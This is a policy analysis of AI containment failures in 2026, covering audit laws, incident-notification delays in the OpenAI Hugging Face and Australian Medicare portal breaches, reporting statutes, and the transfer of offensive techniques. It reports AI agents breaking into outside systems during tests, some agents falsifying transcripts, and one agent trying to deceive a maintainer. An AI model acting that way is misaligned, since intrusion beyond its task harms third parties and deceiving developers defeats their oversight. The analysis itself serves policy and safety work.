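California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, sets up a register of independent verification organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the organisations' expertise, methods and independence, and convene working groups to identify safety standards. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

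An earlier version of the bill included a state standards commission and the power to set minimum safety standards. Amendments of 24 August removed both and made clear that no company has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the amendments in a letter but still considered a state scheme for verifiers premature.

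The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the state must open a public register by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must avoid interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and anyone can report misconduct. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General.

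The legislature weakened one safeguard. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way. The longer ban would have constrained the small group of people who move between AI companies and evaluators.

Neither law provides for inspection of evaluation environments. They could still make a later state or federal audit requirement easier to carry out, because it would need qualified auditors and California will have begun to identify them.

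### The White House accord, the EU and the UK

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No law requires the companies to keep these promises, so the accord leaves open what happens if a company limits its auditor to released models or lets the arrangement lapse.

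The EU AI Act, which is binding, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, including risks from development. By default, this category includes models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The duties are tied to placing a model on the EU market, so a research prototype that never leaves the company may fall outside them.

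Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, signatories are expected to have independent external evaluators test their models, with some exceptions. These tests check the model's abilities and safeguards, so an evaluator could comply with the code and still run them on a badly contained machine, much as Irregular did. The European Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

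No UK statute requires an audit of evaluation environments, whether a developer's or AISI's. AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

The table compares the instruments. A dash marks a point that does not apply or that press accounts of a bill leave open.

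| Instrument | Latest status | Who it covers | Who audits | How often | Internal testing | Contractors and government testers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | In House committee on 9 September 2026 | Large developers | Qualified third party | Yearly | Only where the company's framework covers it | Not bound | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act: licensed assessment | As above | Very large developers | Organisation with a Commerce Department licence | At least every six months | Yes, as "internal use" | Not bound | $1 million a day |
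| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in July 2026 | AI companies | Nobody | — | Possibly, after loss of control | — | — |
| Warner's bill | Introduced | Vendors of AI agents | Independent bodies created by the Federal Trade Commission | — | — | — | — |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Qualified third party | Yearly | Yes, through the framework's section on internal use | Not bound | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
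| California SB 813 | Enacted; in effect from January 2027 | Companies that choose to take part | Registered verification organisation | — | No duty | No duty | None for declining |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 | Auditors | Registered auditor | — | No duty | No duty | Removal from the register and referral |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies | External auditor | — | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty | None |
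| EU AI Act and code | In force | Providers of models with systemic risk | External evaluators; the Commission can also evaluate | Generally for new models, with exceptions | Partly, for models meant for the EU market | Not bound | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The case for compulsion, and the objections

The argument for compulsory audits has three premises. Containment failures harm people who had no part in the test, developers choose what those people find out, and a developer can end any review that depends on its consent. If all three are true, outsiders have an interest in the audit that they cannot protect for themselves.

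The 2026 incidents leave little doubt that failures harm outsiders. Outsiders, such as the owner of a vulnerable website, have no contract through which to demand an audit, as a customer could. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told the Senate Commerce Committee that the scale of the problem is "not commensurate with a self-certification voluntary regime".

Compulsory audits could also harm outsiders by reducing testing. If each evaluation with safeguards off became slow and expensive, developers might run fewer of them and release models without properly measuring their abilities. Irregular's usual turnaround of two to three days leaves no time for an auditor to visit before every test. A fixed cost would also weigh more heavily on a small contractor than on OpenAI.

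This is a good reason to design the duty carefully, but the premise still holds. Periodic audits of automatic pre-run checks would avoid most of the delay. The FRONTIER Act already spares small developers. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that it concerns only a "handful of companies". For a company that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years, the cost of an audit is unlikely to decide whether a test goes ahead. If a law extended to small contractors, the large developers that hire them could pay for their audits.

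A developer could still test less so that there is less to audit. The Illinois law partly guards against this by requiring a company to follow its published framework and justify any material change within 30 days. These requirements would expose a cut in promised tests but might not prevent it.

AI developers made their 2026 disclosures piecemeal and largely on their own terms. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its fourth incident, but an auditor with a legal right of access might have found the missed transcripts sooner.

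The usual objection is that auditors will leak secrets, which in this field include working exploits and access to unrestricted models as well as commercial information. METR's security lapses show that a well-regarded evaluator can lose control of credentials. Industry has raised related concerns about data. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

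Both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act address the risk of leaks by letting companies restrict copying and require auditors to work on company premises. For compliance audits, they also allow restrictions on taking notes. A strict ban would make it very hard to analyse hundreds of long transcripts. The FRONTIER Act has a better rule for licensed assessments: restrictions must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The risk of leaks is much lower for network checks than for transcripts.

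Audit rules can also allow too much secrecy. In Illinois, the state is entitled to see only the company's redacted version of the audit report. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department the full text of licensed assessments and lets officials challenge redactions in the public version. This is a sensible compromise for evaluation environments, where some details should stay confidential but the company shouldn't have the final say on which ones.

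A developer can end a voluntary review, and the possibility of refusal influenced even the wording of METR and Redwood's report on OpenAI. A legal duty would reduce that pressure but not remove it. Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and neither text stops it from hiring a more agreeable one the following year. An auditor assigned by the regulator would be more independent, but none of these laws or bills provides for one.

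Compulsory audits would increase demand for evaluators, who are already scarce. If six companies met the FRONTIER Act's "very large" test, together they would need at least twelve licensed assessments and six compliance audits every year. This work could leave evaluators less time for unexpected incidents.

The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this. Licensed assessments become compulsory only a year after Commerce has licensed an organisation that can take on a client. Assessors can subcontract to specialists, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report each year on whether the market has enough capacity and independence. But a single licence starts that one-year period for every very large developer, even if the licensed organisation can serve only one of them.

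The bill also shields licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. This should encourage firms to enter the market, but it gives them less reason to be careful. Their main remaining incentive to be careful is that an assessor can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

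Environment audits could ease the shortage because a network security specialist can test isolation, credentials and logging without being an expert on AI behaviour. Regulators could save those experts, who are scarcer, for transcripts and incidents.

The most serious objection to the laws as they stand is that audits could create a false sense of safety. A company could receive a signed report that it has "substantially complied" with its framework while its contractor runs an attack agent on a machine that is online by mistake. The risk is greatest in Illinois, where the auditor has no express right to test systems. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed assessors to describe their scope, methods and limitations, but this helps only if people read beyond the conclusion.

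The objections are therefore stronger against a general audit of a developer's safety paperwork than against a narrow duty to open high-risk evaluation environments to inspection. A narrow duty would cost less, expose fewer secrets and produce findings that another auditor could check. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could create much of this duty by writing rules for licensed assessments that require assessors to test the isolation of cyber evaluations. Reaching contractors directly would require Congress to amend the bill or developers to grant inspection rights in their contracts. Government testers would need a separate reviewer, because none of these instruments gives an outsider the right to inspect them.

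## Who must be told when containment fails

After a containment failure, the tester may be the only party who knows about it. Four groups have a claim to be told: the organisation whose systems the agent entered, other users of the same test environment, the regulator and the public. Each needs different details, and some need them sooner than others.

### The organisation that the agent entered

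The victim most urgently needs to be told because it may still be exposed. It needs to know when the agent got in, which systems and accounts the agent used, what the agent took and where the traffic came from, so that the victim can search its logs and change the right passwords. The tester should pass this on within a day or two of discovery, even if some details are missing. Little of this information is dangerous to share with the victim, since it concerns the victim's own systems. The exceptions are details of other victims and working exploits for products that many other organisations use.

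OpenAI waited much longer than that in Australia. In June 2026, one of its agents was researching medical spending without the usual public safeguards. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents the government tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September.

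OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

The case arose in testing, but apparently not in a cyber evaluation, since the agent's task was research. OpenAI said the breaches occurred during the evaluation of an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, which relays a Guardian report, says the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, referred to both training and evaluation. The incident was a containment failure whether it happened in training or evaluation.

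Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

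Wanting more facts is a poor reason to wait four weeks, because Services Australia could have taken the portal offline as soon as it knew that an outsider could get in without a password. OpenAI now appears to act faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

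The choice of recipient also caused delay. Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, heard about it only on 15 September. Copying the agency on the first email would have alerted people used to handling intrusions. On 24 July, the agency had published advice about the Hugging Face attack (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). By then, an OpenAI agent had already been inside an Australian government portal, and nobody in the government knew.

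It is sometimes unclear who the victim is, and a tester that notifies only the platform may miss the person whose account its agent used. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents also used one customer's account on a storage service and another customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. OpenAI reports that neither platform was compromised. AISI handled this well after its July test by working with GitHub to notify the individual users its agents had contacted.

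### Other users of the same environment

A contractor's other customers need to know which configuration was faulty, when it was in use and how to recognise affected runs. They need this within a day or so, because they may be running tests on the same machines. They don't need the victim's name or confidential details of another developer's model.

Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July but formally notified Irregular only on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Until customers heard about the fault, they had no reason to stop testing. The contractual right to have past runs searched would help customers find old incidents, but they also need a prompt warning to prevent new ones.

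The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) distinguishes the number of faults in a test environment from the number of break-ins that result. Other customers mainly need to know about the faults. The public needs both numbers, but Irregular's postmortem did not give the number of break-ins.

### The regulator

A regulator that receives reports from every developer can notice a fault that recurs across companies. It needs a short notice early on and a fuller account later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that the fuller account should answer: how strong the sandbox was, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how the models' safeguards differed from those in the public versions, how long detection took, whether there had been similar incidents before, and how the company intends to restart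 testing.

None of these answers requires a working exploit. A file of unrepaired weaknesses at many companies would attract thieves, so the regulator should receive exploit details only if it has a use for them and can store them safely.

Arnold and Llerena think that after many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, companies can report to government on a fairly relaxed timetable so that they can deal with the damage first. This is reasonable for the full report, but it would be a bad rule for notifying the victim, which also has damage to deal with.

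### The public

The public needs enough information to judge how serious a failure was, how often such failures happen and whether this one is over. The public report can usually wait until the victims have secured their systems. It should leave out attack methods that would still work elsewhere, ways of evading monitoring, and the names of victims who are still vulnerable. Anthropic, for example, held back most of its transcripts in July to protect the affected organisations. Publishing totals is much less risky. AISI published the number of runs, the number that went wrong and the number of unsanctioned actions.

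Victims may want to delay or prevent publication. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Asking for a few days to finish repairs is fair, although the portal had already been offline for three days. A veto would go too far, because it would let an embarrassed company or government department keep a failure secret indefinitely.

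Publication also helps uncover other failures. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI's announcement then prompted Anthropic's search, which exposed the fault at Irregular. OpenAI found the Australian breaches during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both kept quiet, several of these incidents might still be unknown.

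On 16 September OpenAI introduced a voluntary disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but sets no timetable for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been classed as complex. The targets therefore apply only to the less important cases, and OpenAI decides which cases to publish.

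### How long notice took in 2026

The table counts days from the first known unauthorised access. For Anthropic, it covers only the earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July. The company dates that incident only to April, so each Anthropic figure is a range.

| Case | Day 0 | Tester detected it | Tester told the victim | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | Day 9 | Day 9, when Hugging Face already knew of the intrusion | Day 5 from Hugging Face; day 10 from OpenAI |
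| Anthropic, earliest July disclosure | April | Days 85–114 | Days 88–117 | Days 91–120 |
| AISI | 25 July | Day 3 | Before publication; exact date not public | By day 11 |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By day 54 | Day 83 | About day 100 |

OpenAI's first alert in the Hugging Face case came on day 8 and concerned suspicious activity on OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI did not connect it with Hugging Face until the next day. This supports the account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, whose sources said OpenAI noticed the attack only after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. By 5 August, AISI's report was public and OpenAI had also described the test.

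Anthropic was slow to detect its incidents, but it notified the three organisations only three days after identifying the incidents. Its fourth incident took more than seven months to become public. In the Medicare case, at least 29 days passed between detection and notice. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened the Medicare delay, but it would not have made Anthropic find its incidents any sooner.

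### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), large frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if it poses an imminent risk of death or injury. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

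The definition is much narrower than the name suggests. Arnold and Llerena explain that it has four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

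In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack met these conditions, because they couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues have since documented falsified transcripts, so deception is now easier to establish. The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skill, not deception of OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* disagrees, stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

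The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with no injuries and limited financial damage is far from the mass harm the statute contemplates. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". One could reply that hundreds of agents attacking a company together, while some altered the record, is evidence of increased risk. The investigators published their evidence of falsification 16 days after Snow spoke, and it might have changed the assessment.

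The other 2026 cases fit the definition even less well. The models in Irregular's environments got in through an open connection and did not need to deceive their developers. One of AISI's agents tried to deceive an open-source maintainer, but the category covers only deception of the developer. There is no known deception of OpenAI in the Medicare case. SB 53 separately requires large developers to submit to the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This requirement covers unreleased models but does not oblige developers to report incidents.

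New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it applies only to reportable events.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Many intrusions cause none of these harms. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is broader. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm.

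The Hugging Face attack plausibly counts as a serious breach. OpenAI could object that its research prototype was never on the European market, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved. The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger in Europe than in California. Such reports go to regulators, not the public. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, without saying which ones.

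In another incident, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web notes that the incident doesn't clearly fit any of the code's reporting categories, because the agents caused neither a security breach nor measurable harm.

Ordinary breach laws apply whether or not a model has been released, but they place the duty to report on the victim. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must usually notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 also provides for a 72-hour deadline for operators covered by its implementing rules. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't report it, and neither law requires the tester to come forward as the intruder. The Medicare portal held no personal information,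 and the Australian minister was briefed on 18 September that the breach had no regulatory implications.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Does it cover an unreleased model that enters a stranger's system without physical harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 15 days from discovery | Only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk |
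| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the code | Possibly, but doubtful if no model involved is on the EU market |
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours | Yes, if the breach involves personal data |
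| US critical-infrastructure law | The affected operator | 72 hours | Yes, if the victim and the incident meet the law's criteria |

### Whether reporting should be compulsory

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants mandatory reporting of containment failures. He told the New York Times that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, "because reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary", The Indian Express reports. His point is that nobody can tell how common these failures are if companies choose which ones to reveal.

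Later events supported him. In July, KQED warned that the silence of other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, did not mean they had had no incidents. Both companies later confirmed incidents, though Google did so only after a newspaper asked.

Several of the companies involved now support mandatory reporting, at least in principle. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure on 3 August. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. A company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than a rival that stays silent, which gives these companies a commercial reason to want a common rule and is also a good argument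 for one.

OpenAI's proposal applies to conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach, in which the agent obtained non-public statistics. But it might not cover an agent that deleted a stranger's files without reading them, or one that slipped malicious code into a public project. A better trigger for reporting would be any unauthorised access or change to a system outside the test. Officials could then judge the danger after receiving a report, whereas SB 53 requires the developer to judge it before reporting.

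The main objection is that penalties discourage developers from looking for intrusions. Anthropic's search and OpenAI's review found intrusions that the victims had not noticed and that perhaps nobody would otherwise have discovered. Searching is also expensive: OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day on its review, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 specialised chips. Two days of that review cost as much as the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

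The fine is therefore unlikely to deter a company of OpenAI's size. Investigations and lawsuits are a bigger worry. According to The Next Web, 15 states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face attack be preserved, and California's attorney general is reportedly investigating. A deadline that runs from discovery adds to the incentive not to look for containment failures, because a developer that doesn't look may never face the deadline.

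This objection is serious if the duty covers only known incidents, but much weaker if the law also requires developers to keep logs and search them. OpenAI's proposal would partly do this by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company has a reason to do a poor risk assessment if it must report only what the assessment finds and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

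Penalties should be heavier for concealing a containment failure, or failing to search for one, than for an accident that the developer reports promptly. Nobody has yet tested such a scheme on AI developers, so it is uncertain how well it would work. A regulator would still need a way to check the searches, which an environment audit could provide.

### Protecting those who report early

A developer may hesitate to report early because its first account could be wrong and a claimant might later quote it in court. The US critical-infrastructure law deals with this by keeping reports made under it out of evidence, though claimants can still prove what happened from other records. A law on containment failures could give developers the same protection, which would encourage frank early reports without excusing the failure.

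Penalties could also be reduced for AI developers who notify the victim and the regulator within a few days of discovering a containment failure. OpenAI would not have qualified in the Medicare case. Similarly, in US aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run scheme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes are excluded. Reduced penalties for developers should not remove a victim's right to compensation, because the owner of a deleted database has lost just as much whether or not the developer reported promptly.

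Employees need protection as well. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can flag an incident, but the company's safety and alignment teams decide what happens next. An employee who disagrees with their decision needs another place to report the incident. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, exempts their reports from public-records requests.

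The same exemption covers developers' incident reports, which the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts through a confidential channel. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the text of the law published by the law firm Sidley, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer to report. Before sharing a report with other parts of government, officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

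Confidentiality can go too far. CalMatters (2025) notes that even California's governor and legislators may not see information that companies call trade secrets. The state will publish its first report on incidents in 2027. Arnold and Llerena also criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, because a state agency may lack the expertise or authority to act on a national security risk. They want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, and note that the EU AI Act allows confidential information to be shared with non-EU countries under suitable agreements.

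A report in two parts would reconcile most of these needs. The first part would give the dates, the cause, the number of organisations affected and the state of repairs, and the regulator could publish it once the victims were safe. The second would give the logs and technical findings to named officials with secure storage. Neither part needs to include working exploits, since it is the software's maker who has to fix the flaw.

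Even without exploits, the second part could teach a skilled reader how to repeat an attack. The law should therefore restrict its use to repair, investigation and oversight. Otherwise police or intelligence services could obtain attack methods from developers' accident reports.

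## What counts as transferring an offensive technique

A law that bars police and intelligence services from taking attack methods from accident reports has to define what they may not take. Transfer means passing an offensive technique from the people who tested it to other people, or putting it to another purpose. The material passed on must be detailed enough for the recipient to use or rebuild the technique. Publishing a success rate is therefore not a transfer, but handing over the transcript behind it may be. Theft isn't a transfer either, because nobody chose to pass anything on, although a stolen exploit is just as dangerous.

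### What can be transferred

A vulnerability is the most specific item, and a single sentence may be enough to pass it on. It can stay useful for many years if nobody notices it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists one flaw that had been in Firefox for 15 years and another for 20. Even after a vulnerability is fixed, it remains useful against machines whose owners haven't installed the fix.

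An exploit is a file, so it is as easy to copy as a description of a vulnerability, and it saves the recipient the sometimes considerable work of turning the flaw into an attack. Mozilla explains that even a serious Firefox flaw is usually not enough to take over the browser, because an attacker has to combine several exploits to get through its layers of protection. Fixing one flaw can break such a chain, but the other exploits still work and could be used in a new one.

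An attack procedure is a method that works against many targets, such as guessing weak passwords and then searching each machine for more credentials. It can keep working for years because there is no single flaw to repair, but a design change can defeat it. Mozilla had redesigned part of Firefox to close off one route out of the browser's sandbox, and its logs show AI models trying that route many times without success.

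Agent set-ups are easy to copy, and they can stay useful after the flaws they find are fixed and the models they were written for are replaced. Mozilla built one to search for Firefox bugs and says that swapping in a newer model is trivial, although much of the process around it is specific to Mozilla's own code. Attackers value set-ups too. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses a campaign against roughly 30 organisations, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used familiar open-source hacking tools and put their effort into the software that connected those tools to Claude.

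A training environment is a set of practice targets with automatic scoring that a developer uses to improve a model rather than measure it. Most capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges could serve this purpose. The flaws in the targets are deliberate, so nobody needs to repair them. The environment becomes less useful as models learn to solve everything in it.

The most general item is the unrestricted model, whose value doesn't depend on any particular flaw. A developer can monitor and withdraw access to the model, but it can't take back a copy of the weights, and whoever holds the copy can run it without the developer's filters. Outsiders can also copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) warned Congress about "adversarial distillation", training a model on a stronger model's outputs against the provider's terms. This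 passes on the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards.

| Item | How long it stays useful | How easily it is copied | Does repair destroy its value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Until users install a fix | Very easily | Yes, on updated machines |
| Exploit | Usually as long as the flaw, or less | Very easily | Mostly, but parts may be reusable |
| Attack procedure | Often years | Easily | Not unless designers block the whole method |
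| Agent set-up | Across several models | Easily, though parts may need adapting | No |
| Training environment | Until models master it | Easily, though a large range needs many machines | No |
| Model access | Until the developer withdraws it | Through a shared account or stolen credential | No |
| Model weights | Until much better models or defences exist | Easily for anyone who can reach the files | No |

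### Where a technique can go

The most familiar transfer is a report to the software's maker, so that the maker can fix the flaw. Other people may also handle the report. Anthropic has hired six outside security firms to check its models' findings, and it aims to involve an external coordinator if a maintainer does not answer within 15 days. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally publishes after 90 days. For flaws it reports from January 2027, the target falls to 30 days for the more serious ones and 45 days for the rest, or sooner if a patch appears. Once there is a patch, Anthropic normally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it.

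A report to the maker can also become public much sooner. In November 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received 45 reports from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how he posted them as public issues over several days, under a new curl policy meant to let more people help. Most were minor, but if one had been serious, a transfer meant for repair would have made the flaw public before anyone had written a fix.

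Defenders may receive techniques, tools or access to a model. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can secure their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company also offers qualifying customers the agent set-up it developed with those organisations. A separate programme let security professionals use Anthropic's models without some of the usual safeguards. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026), Anthropic merged the two programmes into three tiers of access in October.

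A transfer into a commercial product is harder to identify. Anthropic's *Claude Security* advertises a code-scanning service based on abilities the company refined through hacking competitions, work with national laboratories and searches of real software. Customers do not receive the exploits from that work. There has been a transfer if the service includes an agent set-up that came out of the tests, but not if Anthropic's engineers merely became better at their jobs.

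Training the next model on test material is a transfer even inside one company, because the material now serves a different purpose.

Transfers to foreign partners are already routine, since AISI, a British government body, can test an American model only if its developer provides access. Developers are unsure how freely they can share other material. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on which security information companies may exchange under export control law.

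Knowing that a technique went to an intelligence or military body reveals little about how that body will use it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI secure its evaluations, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. An exploit sent there so that the vulnerability can be fixed would reach an organisation that also gathers intelligence. A useful definition of transfer therefore has to include the recipient's permitted purpose and treat a later change of purpose as a new transfer.

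Publication differs from the other transfers because the publisher cannot choose the recipients or take the material back. It may still help defenders. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, but it released a small sample early to persuade other projects to start searching their own code.

### Hard cases

What a published benchmark of exploits transfers depends on its contents. If it contains only flawed programs and a scorer, it transfers a training environment. If it also includes working exploits, it transfers those as well. Using only known flaws with available patches reduces the danger, but not for people who have yet to install the patches. Publication is also useful because outsiders can repeat a developer's measurements. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses published benchmarks partly for this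 reason. Anthropic had first measured Mythos Preview by having it search for zero-days, which the company could not immediately show to anyone else.

When a researcher leaves AISI for an intelligence agency, their general skill in testing models does not count as an offensive technique. A definition that covered it would make it almost impossible to change jobs. But the researcher may remember an undisclosed vulnerability well enough to describe it to new colleagues. Doing so would be a transfer, even though no file moved and nothing appeared in a storage log. Keeping an old account with access to an unrestricted model would also be a transfer. An institute could at least close the account and record which undisclosed vulnerabilities the person had seen. Secondments are harder, because the researcher works for both bodies and may not know which one they were working for when they learned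 something.

*Transcripts as training data.* A transcript may describe an attack on one product, but a model trained on many transcripts can learn procedures that work on other products. Fixing the flaws in the original products does not remove what the model has learned. Using the transcripts to train a monitor that recognises attacks is also a transfer, but it is much less worrying if the monitor can only raise an alarm. If another developer obtains the transcripts and trains on them, the result is close to distillation.

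A company's security team may take an exploit from an evaluation and run it on the company's own network to see whether its defences hold. This is a transfer to defenders, because the purpose has changed from measuring a model to protecting a network. It is also literally operational use, since the systems are real and outside the original test. The owner's consent distinguishes it from an intrusion. That consent does not extend to a cloud provider's machines or a customer's data, so the company needs to know exactly which systems and data the exploit will reach. If the flaw is in another company's product and nobody has told the maker, the company could also protect itself while every other user remains exposed.

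### How many flaws models found, and how many people repaired

The best evidence on how long techniques stay useful comes from Project Glasswing and the maintainers who received its reports. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the first figures for open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
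|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for one roughly tripled. Some of these reports were recent, and some may have been wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without announcing them. A flaw counts as patched once a fix exists, even if users haven't installed it.

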